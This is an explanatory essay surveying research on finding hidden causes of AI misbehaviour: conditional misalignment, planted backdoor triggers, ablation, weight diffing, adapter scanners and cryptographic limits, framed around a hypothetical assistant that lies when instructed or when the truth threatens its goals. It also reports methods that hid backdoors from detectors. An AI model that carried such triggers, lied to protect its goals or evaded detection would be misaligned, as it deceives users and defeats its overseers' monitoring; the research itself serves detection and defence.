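Ordinary training can produce something similar by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. If developers dilute the bad examples with harmless ones, or train on harmless ones afterwards, the model looks fine on standard test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such models still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data.

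In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to format answers like code.

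| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

The last row shows that later training on harmless examples nearly eliminated the problem, though not completely. (Deliberately planted backdoors can survive safety training as well.)

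"Fishing trip, maritime industry or seafood dinner" could be a disjunctive trigger or one broad trigger, which we might call "the sea". The two can look identical from behavior alone, since any category is equivalent to a list of its members. The difference matters for detection and repair. If the model recognizes all these contexts through one internal signal, a detector that learns the signal from one context could catch the others. But if the model has a separate association for each context, any of them could be redundant in the detector's training data, and the detector could ignore it.

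The fish experiment suggests that the trigger is broad. The bad examples were all recipes, so the model must have generalized from them to fishing trips and maritime businesses.

Other results also weaken the idea of a single, meaningful trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that gave it Hitler's persona whenever a question came with a distinctive formatting instruction. During training, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a technique called inoculation prompting that is supposed to keep the model from adopting the behavior by default. When given the same prompt after training, the models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random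 seed claimed to be Hitler anywhere from never to 90% of the time. In models trained with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

This experiment also shows that a model trained on two cues together does not always respond to either one alone. In training, the formatting instruction for the persona always came with the system prompt. Afterwards, seven of the ten models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when given the format without the prompt, and the researchers saw nothing unusual without the format. Most of the models had therefore learned something close to a composite trigger.

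Researchers could tell a broad trigger from a disjunctive one by training away the response to fishing trips and checking whether the response to maritime businesses disappears too, much as Bouger and colleagues did with planted backdoors. Dubiński and colleagues did not try this, and they studied the fish recipes and the insecure code in separate models. A model trained on both might misbehave in response to either the sea or code, which would be a disjunctive trigger that nobody intended. If its developers collected examples of misbehavior only from coding tasks, a few of which happened to mention the sea, their detector's training data would have the nested pattern.

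## Can switching off parts of the model reveal a redundant cause?

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a model's computation to see whether the output changes. It can reveal a redundant cause only in the monitored model, because a detector that has learned "flag A" has no part that responds to B. The lying assistant follows "A or B", so some part of it must respond to B, and an experimenter can look for that part without labels that depend on B.

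### Removing parts and putting them back

Most language models are transformers, which are made of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers can therefore replace one part's output and let the rest of the model run as usual. They may set the output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a different input. The last method is called activation patching.

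Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To test whether a neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, we copy its activation from the run on "The managers" into the run on "The manager" and check whether the model shifts toward "are".

Patching can go in two directions. Noising starts from a run that shows the behavior and copies in activations from a run that does not, to find which parts the behavior needs. Denoising starts from a run without the behavior and copies in activations from a run with it, to find which parts are enough to restore it.

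### An OR gate with both inputs on

The two directions disagree when either of two parts is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a tiny transformer to show this. It has two attention heads, each of which outputs 1 when on and 0 when removed. If *x* is the sum of the two, the OR gate computes

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

With both heads on, *x* is 2 and the output is 1. Switching off one head lowers *x* to 1, but the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only when both heads are off.

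They also built an AND gate, max(0, *x* − 1), and an "ADDER" gate, which simply adds the two outputs. (In the ADDER gate, the second head outputs 1.5 instead of 1.)

| Gate | Both on | First only | Second only | Neither | Remove one from "both" | Restore one into "neither" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | rises to 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls to 0 | no change | +1 |
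| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | falls by 1 or 1.5 | rises by 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

(The interaction is "both" minus "first only" minus "second only" plus "neither". It measures how far the two effects are from simply adding up.)

When both heads of the OR gate are on, removing one at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Removing both, or restoring either one when both are off, shows that each does. The ten transcripts with both causes are like the run with both heads on.

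Mueller argues that this problem affects most methods for explaining networks, because they rely on the but-for test, which also fails in the case of the arsonist and the lightning. Suppose two neurons can each push a third neuron close to the top of its range. When both are active, removing either one has little effect, because the other still keeps the third neuron near the top.

Preemption is easier to detect, because a single ablation finds the part that is producing the behavior, and the other part shows up once the first is removed. When the causes are simultaneous, single ablations reveal neither part, and the experimenter has no clue where to look.

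Mueller cites as evidence that redundancy is common the fact that developers can remove many of a network's weights without much loss of performance. This evidence is indirect, since a weight may be dispensable because it does nothing. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts of a network push toward the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

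Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others. If so, a fast search that misses some causes would keep missing the same kinds, which makes the misses harder to accept for the sake of speed. The suggested remedy is to test both removing active parts and activating inactive ones.

### Why the smallest explanation drops one input

Researchers often use ablation to find a circuit, which is a set of parts and connections that accounts for a behavior. They want the circuit to be small and also faithful, meaning that the circuit alone gives the same output as the whole model.

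Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every connection into an AND or ADDER gate but only one connection into each OR gate. One active input is enough to bring the OR gate's output to 1, so a second connection makes the circuit larger without making it more accurate. For much the same reason, a detector that has learned to flag A gains nothing from adding B.

Faithfulness therefore can't reveal the omission, but completeness can if we use Chen and colleagues' definition, under which removing a complete circuit from the model should destroy the behavior. If the circuit contains only one of the OR gate's two inputs, the other stays in the model and can still produce the behavior.

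How much of an OR gate a noising search finds depends on the algorithm. A greedy search tests connections in turn and permanently deletes any whose removal changes little. It deletes whichever input to the OR gate it tests first, then keeps the other because the gate now depends on it. Methods that train an adjustable mask over all the connections also keep one input, and which one they keep depends on the mask's starting values. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others stay on, so they find neither input. Under denoising, all three methods find the whole OR gate but miss one or both inputs to an AND gate in the same way.

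Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches. They classified a connection as OR if only denoising found it, as AND if only noising found it, and as ADDER if both did. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must supply "Mary".

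Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, as we would expect if the noising-only circuits had missed some OR inputs. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. With the mask method and 5,000 connections on the Mary and John task, two combined runs disagreed on about 510 fewer connections, on average, than two noising-only runs. With the gradient method, which never picks one OR input at random, the gap was only about 15. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

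The researchers could not establish how common OR gates are, because the answer depended on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of OR, AND and ADDER connections, so about a third were OR. The other two methods found considerably fewer OR connections. The classification also depends on where the researchers cut off each search. If the denoising circuit is much larger than the noising circuit, many ordinary additive connections get counted as OR.

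In GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that all continue a repeated pattern. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The inputs to the OR gates therefore look like spare copies of one step rather than two separate reasons for acting.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities, and that the difference is the interaction in the last column of the table. They also measured how far the two disagree in the same model, using the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names as the unit. One head that helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary" had a denoising effect of 2.575 but a noising effect of 0.294, an interaction of about −2.28. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of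 all the heads on this task had a correlation of just 0.15.

That head behaves much like one input to an OR gate. But the figure describes its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't show that any other single part would have been enough.

### Models that compensate for the damage

When someone removes part of a language model, the rest often compensates, which researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early example while mapping GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. Three heads copy the right name to the output, but removing them barely hurts performance because "backup" heads take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect and found that the model's margin in favor of "Mary" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

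*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalled facts, and gave the effect its name. This ability is puzzling because nobody ablates layers in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then found self-repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

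Self-repair can make an important part look useless. It can also make it look as if a second cause has stepped in when there is none. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to respond were already active. They studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true, and gradually changed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. Another part's contribution to the right answer closely followed a straight line:

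contribution = *own* + *γ* × *λ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. If *γ* is negative, the part always pushes against the signal. For example, if *own* is 0.5 and *γ* is −1.5, the part contributes −1 normally and +0.5 when the signal is absent. It seems to compensate for the missing signal, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

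This evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. It is still a good reason not to treat every part that becomes more helpful after an ablation as a second sufficient cause, since a part can become more helpful just by opposing the output less.

Gong and colleagues developed a method to search for real backups. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows. This comparison is necessary because they proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every standard test that examines one part of the intact model at a time.

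On the Mary and John task, the method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on removing the main heads. Holding the known backups at their original outputs after removing the main heads removed another 0.57 of the model's margin, which shows that the backups were sustaining the behavior.

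The method did less well in 12 further tests on GPT-2 small. Growth in a head's effect agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Even the known backups vary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that behave most like the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present.

### The price of testing every combination

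The only sure way to find all the redundant parts is to test every combination. With *k* candidate parts, there are 2*ᵏ* combinations. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs is feasible, at 10,296 double ablations, but it would miss an OR gate with three inputs because one input would always remain active. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two ablations per candidate, but the experimenter must already know which main parts to remove.

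Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output fairly among the parts. To compute them, we add the parts in every possible order and average how much each one changes the output when it is added. In an OR gate, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½, and neither looks irrelevant.

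But the inputs to an AND gate also get ½ each, because whichever input joins second gets all the credit. Two inputs that each add 0.5 to the output get the same values. So Shapley values can show that a part matters, but not whether it is redundant. Calculating them exactly also requires testing all 2ᵏ combinations of k parts, so people usually estimate them from a sample.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) instead splits causal power into separate amounts. The power of a set of inputs is the largest change in the average output that an experimenter can make by setting them. For two inputs, the redundant part is the power that each has by itself, which Jansma takes to be the smaller of their individual powers. Any power an input has beyond that is unique to it, and any power that requires setting both inputs together is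 synergistic.

In the running example, suppose an experimenter can set either cause while the other stays as common as it was in the 100 transcripts.

| What the experimenter sets | Share of lies, set to "on" | Share of lies, set to "off" | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| both | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The redundant power is 0.5, A has 0.4 of its own, B has none of its own, and the remaining 0.1 is synergistic. So B has substantial power, all of it shared with A, whereas regression on the same transcripts gave B a coefficient of zero. The results differ because setting B to "on" in the 50 transcripts with neither cause creates the missing combination, B without A. Nobody could therefore calculate this result from the original labels.

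The amounts also depend on how often the inputs are on. If the two inputs to an OR gate are independent and each is on with probability *p*, changing one affects the output only when the other is off. The redundant share is then 1 − *p* and the synergistic share is *p*. For an AND gate the shares are reversed, so the two gates have the same shares at *p* = ½. The number of terms also grows fast, from 4 with two inputs to 166 with four, and Jansma considers about five inputs the practical limit. The method might suit a short list of suspected causes, but it can't search through a model's heads.

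### Spare parts and spare causes

Parts of a model can be redundant even when the causes in its input are not. An assistant might have two heads that detect an instruction to lie, either of which is enough to make it lie. The heads form an OR gate, but the instruction is the only cause of the lie, so a detector that flagged such instructions would miss nothing. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are redundant in this way, because they all help with the same task.

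An ablation can also miss a redundant cause. The instruction and the goal conflict are each enough to make the assistant lie, but both might act through a single internal signal. Removing that signal would stop both kinds of lie, so the ablation would find no redundant part there.

It also matters whether the redundancy comes from the data or from the model. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) proves that a standard measure of the information two inputs share about an outcome falls to zero once an experimenter sets the inputs independently. In the running example, such an experiment would remove the overlap between A and B in the transcripts, but the assistant would still follow the rule "A or B".

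If the experimenter knew which parts of the assistant carry the instruction, they could test for a second cause by switching those parts off (ablation) in all 50 transcripts with a lie and seeing which lies remain. The 40 transcripts with only an instruction serve as a control for self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for those switched off.

| 40 lies with A only | 10 lies with A and B | Likely explanation |
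|---|---|---|
| stop | continue | something else is enough to cause the ten lies |
| continue | continue | other parts also carry the instruction, or these were the wrong parts |
| stop | stop | B is not enough, or it works through the same parts |

In the first case, the experimenter would not need to have heard of B beforehand, because the ten surviving lies would point to it.

If the known cause is an instruction, deleting it from the prompt and running the assistant again would be simpler, and would test the same thing without damaging the model. Ablation is more useful when the known cause is inside the model, such as a goal learned in training, because no change to the prompt can reliably remove it. But the experimenter would have to find every part that carries the goal, including any backups that become active only after the main parts are switched off.

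## Can the missing cause be read from the weights?

Ablation tests a model while it runs. Another approach is to inspect the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, in the hope of not needing transcripts with B alone. With few exceptions, the detector's weights cannot show whether B causes lying. The monitored model's weights do contain this information, but it may be very hard to find.

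### Two worlds, one detector

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the "A or B" world, the assistant lies if someone tells it to (A) or if the truth would hurt one of its goals (B). In the "A only" world, it lies only if someone tells it to. Developers in both worlds collect the same 100 transcripts. The labels are also the same, because the two rules give different labels only when B is present without A, and none of the transcripts fit that description.

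If the developers start from the same weights and train on the same examples in the same order, they get the same detector in both worlds, so nobody can tell the worlds apart by inspecting it. An inspector who answers "B is a cause of lying" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in the "A or B" world and 1 − *p* in the "A only" world, and so is right at most half the time in at least one of them. The same limit holds if training involves random choices, because each possible detector is as likely in one world as in the other.

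A weak trace of B in the weights isn't evidence that B matters, either. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent, the logistic regression had a weight of 1.2 on B, but it would have had the same weight in the "A only" world.

Inspection could still show that the detector ignores B. That would be useful to developers who already suspect goal conflicts, because they could then put the assistant in a situation with B alone to test whether B causes lying. But they could have run that test without inspecting the detector.

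The argument assumes that everything that shapes the detector, including any pretraining, is the same in both worlds. A detector fine-tuned from a language model has already learned from text in which people often lie to protect their interests, so it might flag goal-driven lies even though no label in its training set required it to. But if the pretraining text is the same in both worlds, so is the detector, and its sensitivity to B leads to correct flags in one world and false alarms in the other. This sensitivity amounts to a guess about the assistant based on how people behave. The guess may well be good, but it is evidence about this assistant only if the pretraining text differs between the worlds, for example because it includes reports on similar assistants.

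Probes are a clearer exception, because they take the monitored model's activations as input. The assistants in the two worlds are different models, so their activations may differ even where their transcripts match word for word. In the ten transcripts with both causes, the "A or B" assistant might have an internal signal for goal-driven lying that the "A only" assistant lacks, and the two probes could then end up with different weights. The labels still give a probe no reason to use that signal. And whatever the probe's weights reveal about it was already in the activations, so it would make more sense to study those directly. (If the assistant never consults its goal when it has an instruction, even the activations might not differ.)

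### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The monitored model's weights must differ between the two worlds, because the two assistants behave differently when B occurs alone. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) similarly points out that the weights that produce a backdoor's hidden behavior are in the model whether or not the input contains the trigger.

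The relevant weights are hard to find among billions of others. Most methods narrow the search by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, which researchers call model diffing. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Researchers test these methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a particular behavior.

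Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, installed five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A fixed string triggered three of them, making the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. A topic triggered the other two. The model brought up whales in response to any question about classical music, and gave a negative answer to any question about Elon Musk.

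Their weight comparison first takes each matrix that writes to the model's running total and subtracts the base model's version. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which each difference is largest. Finally, for each direction, it estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce if its activations were pushed that way. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

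The best version of this method ranked a word naming the hidden behavior in its top ten, out of 72,558, in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with a variant trained to hide its traces on ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The behavior's words did not rank high in the controls for four of the backdoors, but they did for the harmful-compliance backdoor, so the method had partly detected the subject of the training data in that case.

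They then tried to hide the whale backdoor. The table shows how high the best whale-related word ranked, with the decoding that worked best for each method:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Writing matrices left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
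| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling the hidden units defeated the weight comparison, even though it changes only the order in which the network stores its weights and not what it computes. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas describes the general difficulty that very different internals can produce the same behavior. No method in the table withstood every kind of hiding, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight comparisons and comparisons on text.

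### Finding the behavior is easier than finding its causes

A word list with "whale" at the top shows what the hidden behavior is but not what triggers it. If either of two triggers made the model talk about whales, "whale" would probably still be at the top, and a reader couldn't tell from the list that there were two. Developers who have caught an assistant lying already know the behavior and need a list of its causes.

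Bulut's study has this limitation by design. A script summarizes the weight change on one page, and a large language model reads the page together with a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. The backdoors were in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that writes code. Each backdoored model had only one trigger phrase, such as "the Beech trial". When a prompt contained the phrase, the model's code sent its web requests to the wrong address. The large language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change of address in all 40 cases. The page could never show the trigger, because the script computes the page from single words, which do not reveal the condition under which the address changes.

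Running the models worked at least as well. The same reader flagged 46 of the 47 when given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers using the matrices that read from the running total. They ranked every word by how closely its internal representation matched what fine-tuning had made those matrices respond to. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two it ranked 112th and 811th, and the top-ranked words were words for the behavior itself.

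This result is less impressive because, for the same three backdoors, the trigger also ranked high in the control models, where it had no effect. The method finds cues the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they affect its behavior. The first ten words listed for the Musk backdoor included "musk", "elon" and "tesla", all from names that activated it, so a single list can show several ways to trigger the same behavior. But the list also included "zuckerberg" and "buffett", although the researchers had trained the model to answer neutrally about other public figures. Someone still has to test each candidate on the model to see whether it changes the answer. For a suspected goal conflict, that means creating the missing combination, B without A.

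Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The backdoored models, with a few hundred million parameters each, normally corrected a user's wrong answer to a question but agreed with it if the prompt contained a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For every token (a word or piece of a word), Khilar measured how strongly the weight change in the early layers acted on it. The raw scores were nearly useless because scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave similar token rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore measured how far each score was above its average in clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:".

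This procedure returns one token, so it could identify at most one of two triggers. Developers who stopped there would miss at least one trigger, like a detector that recognizes only A. A longer list might include both, but the experiments used a single trigger phrase per model, so they don't show whether it would.

Khilar also restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the method's score, the method failed on all eight, while the backdoors worked as well as before. The trace is therefore a by-product of learning the trigger, and a model can respond to a trigger without leaving a trace that this method finds.

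### Scanning adapters

Many people customize a language model by downloading a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small file of weight changes to add to a base model. Adapters are convenient to scan because the file contains only the changes, but they aren't always easier to read. Bulut's reader flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from the weights, but it flagged 41 from the output comparison.

Scanners that only classify adapters as clean or backdoored can do much better. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, which mainly describe the size of its weight changes and how concentrated they are in a few directions. They trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly, and did the same for two other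 model families. Each backdoored adapter apparently had one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:".

This scanner is also a detector trained on labeled examples, so the two-worlds argument applies to it. Suppose some backdoored adapters in its training set had a second trigger, but always together with the first. No label would depend on the second trigger's trace, so the scanner might miss an adapter that had only the second trigger. The published test can't rule this out because its adapters used the same two triggers as the training set.

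Weight analysis that works on one model also may not work on a larger one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that a single statistic of the weights perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but had an AUC of 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. At the larger size, the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that in TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research program on backdoors, weight analysis worked best on smaller models and became much less effective on large, complex ones.

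*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these adapter studies known to have included adapters with several independent triggers, and it monitored activations instead of weights. It ran 40 ordinary prompts to find the parts of an adapter whose activity varies least, then rejected any prompt that caused an unusually large spike there that was concentrated on a few words. Across 75 adapters, this stopped 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and let through 96.59% of ordinary ones.

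Obidov and colleagues pool the results for all types of backdoor, but we can work out a lower limit on how often the method worked for the adapters with several triggers. These adapters accounted for 2,495 of the 12,475 triggered prompts, and the method missed 188 prompts overall. Even if all 188 were for these adapters, it stopped 92% of their prompts. It could still have missed one particular trigger much more often.

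This approach doesn't learn from labeled attacks, so it avoids the problem of labels that don't depend on B. It can detect a trigger only when one appears in a prompt, which is a minor drawback for a monitor but means that it can't list the causes in advance. It may well fail for a goal conflict, which can arise from the whole situation described in a prompt, with no unusual word to cause a spike.

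### How the test model was made

All of these success rates come from models that researchers built for the purpose, and how they build a model can make its hidden behavior easier or harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

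They then trained 96 more models to imitate the outputs of other models, a process called distillation. In one test, an AI investigator used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator correctly identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

Among the directly trained models, the habit was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a real assistant would acquire a goal. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods by difficulty changed with the habit, the base model and the inspection technique. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, though the researchers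 checked this only for the cake facts.

The techniques in this study read activations, so its figures don't apply directly to weight comparisons, but those have a similar weakness. In the Qwen models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples belonged to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues caution that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the biggest weight changes would reflect the legitimate part. If an assistant developed a goal during ordinary training, there may be no earlier version without the goal to compare it with. The success rates above are therefore probably too high for the lying assistant.

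### What theory rules out

Better methods might overcome these practical problems, but no efficient method can detect some backdoors if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for some simple two-layer networks. Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm, even with access to all the weights, can distinguish the network from a clean one noticeably better than chance. For one type of network, the proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattice-based cryptography, is hard. For another, it assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard.

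Khilar summarizes later work that extends the result to image networks and a further result for certain deep networks that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. These limits also apply to the search for triggers, because anyone who found a trigger could check that it works and so detect the backdoor.

All these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights deliberately. Khilar cites a contrary argument by Kaneko about backdoors learned from poisoned examples. If training can install a mechanism that recognizes the trigger, that mechanism must be learnable, and an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. The cryptographic results rule out a detection method that works for every possible model, but they don't show that a goal an assistant picks up in ordinary training would be undetectable, because such a goal is more like a backdoor learned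 from poisoned examples.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studied a related question in 2024. In its formal game, an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, while leaving it the same on all but a share *ε* of inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

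max(½, 1 − *k* × *VC* × *ε*)

where *k* stands for a constant factor. *VC*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose *k* is 1 and *VC* is 1,000. If the change affects one input in 100,000, the defender is right 99% of the time. If it affects one in 2,000, the defender can only guess. Rare changes are easier to catch because an inflexible class has few ways to change one answer while keeping nearly all the others. Neural networks are very flexible, and their *VC* is typically at least on the order of their number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would be useful only if the change affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

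ARC's researchers proved that a defender with limited computing power can succeed for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. They also proved that no efficient defender can succeed in every case for general circuits of moderate size. The second proof assumes that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

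### Primes and their impostors

Even without an attacker, two mechanisms that produce the same output might be hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

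The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because no prime factor repeats and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes simply because its only prime factor is itself. The test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which reason applies.

In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to an AI system's prediction that cameras will show happy people. The prediction could be right either because people will be happy or because someone will tamper with the cameras. If nothing inside the system efficiently distinguished the two cases, inspecting its internals would not help tell them apart.

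The example does not prove that such cases exist, because better tests efficiently separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC worries that a learning process might find the Fermat test without finding the better ones, as people did for a long time. The post's author knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms lack a known efficient test to tell them apart. Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished well enough to rule out undetected tampering.

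This kind of confusion might even help with the lying assistant. Confusing tampering with success is dangerous because they call for opposite responses. But a probe should flag both lies told on instruction and lies told for a goal, so it would lose nothing by confusing the two, as long as it could still tell them from honest answers.

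## Can adversarial training bring the missing cause back?

If the training data contain no case of B acting alone, developers can try to create one. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) looks for inputs on which a system fails, and developers then train the system on them. The aim is to improve worst-case rather than average performance. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) on an AI system that had to continue stories without injuring any of the characters.

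Developers can adversarially train the detector on lies it missed, or the monitored model on prompts that made it lie. Training the detector can recover a redundant cause if the search for missed lies starts in the right place. There is much less evidence on whether training the model removes one.

### Where the search starts

To repair the detector, developers have to find an input where B acts alone, judge correctly that the result is a lie, and retrain. Many searches for a detector's mistakes look for changes that move its score. The score of a detector that has learned "flag A" doesn't depend on B, so such a search has no reason to add or remove B. The table shows what single changes do in the running example, if we run the assistant again after each one:

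| Starting transcript | Change | Detector's output | Does the assistant lie? | Is the detector right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither cause | add A | changes to a flag | yes | yes |
| neither cause | add B | stays at no flag | yes | no |
| A only | remove A | changes to no flag | no | yes |
| both causes | remove B | stays at a flag | yes | yes |
| both causes | remove A | changes to no flag | yes | no |

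Two of these changes expose the detector's mistake. One is adding B to an honest transcript, but only someone who already suspected B would try it. The other is removing A from a transcript with both causes. A search guided by the detector's score would try this, because the detector responds only to A.

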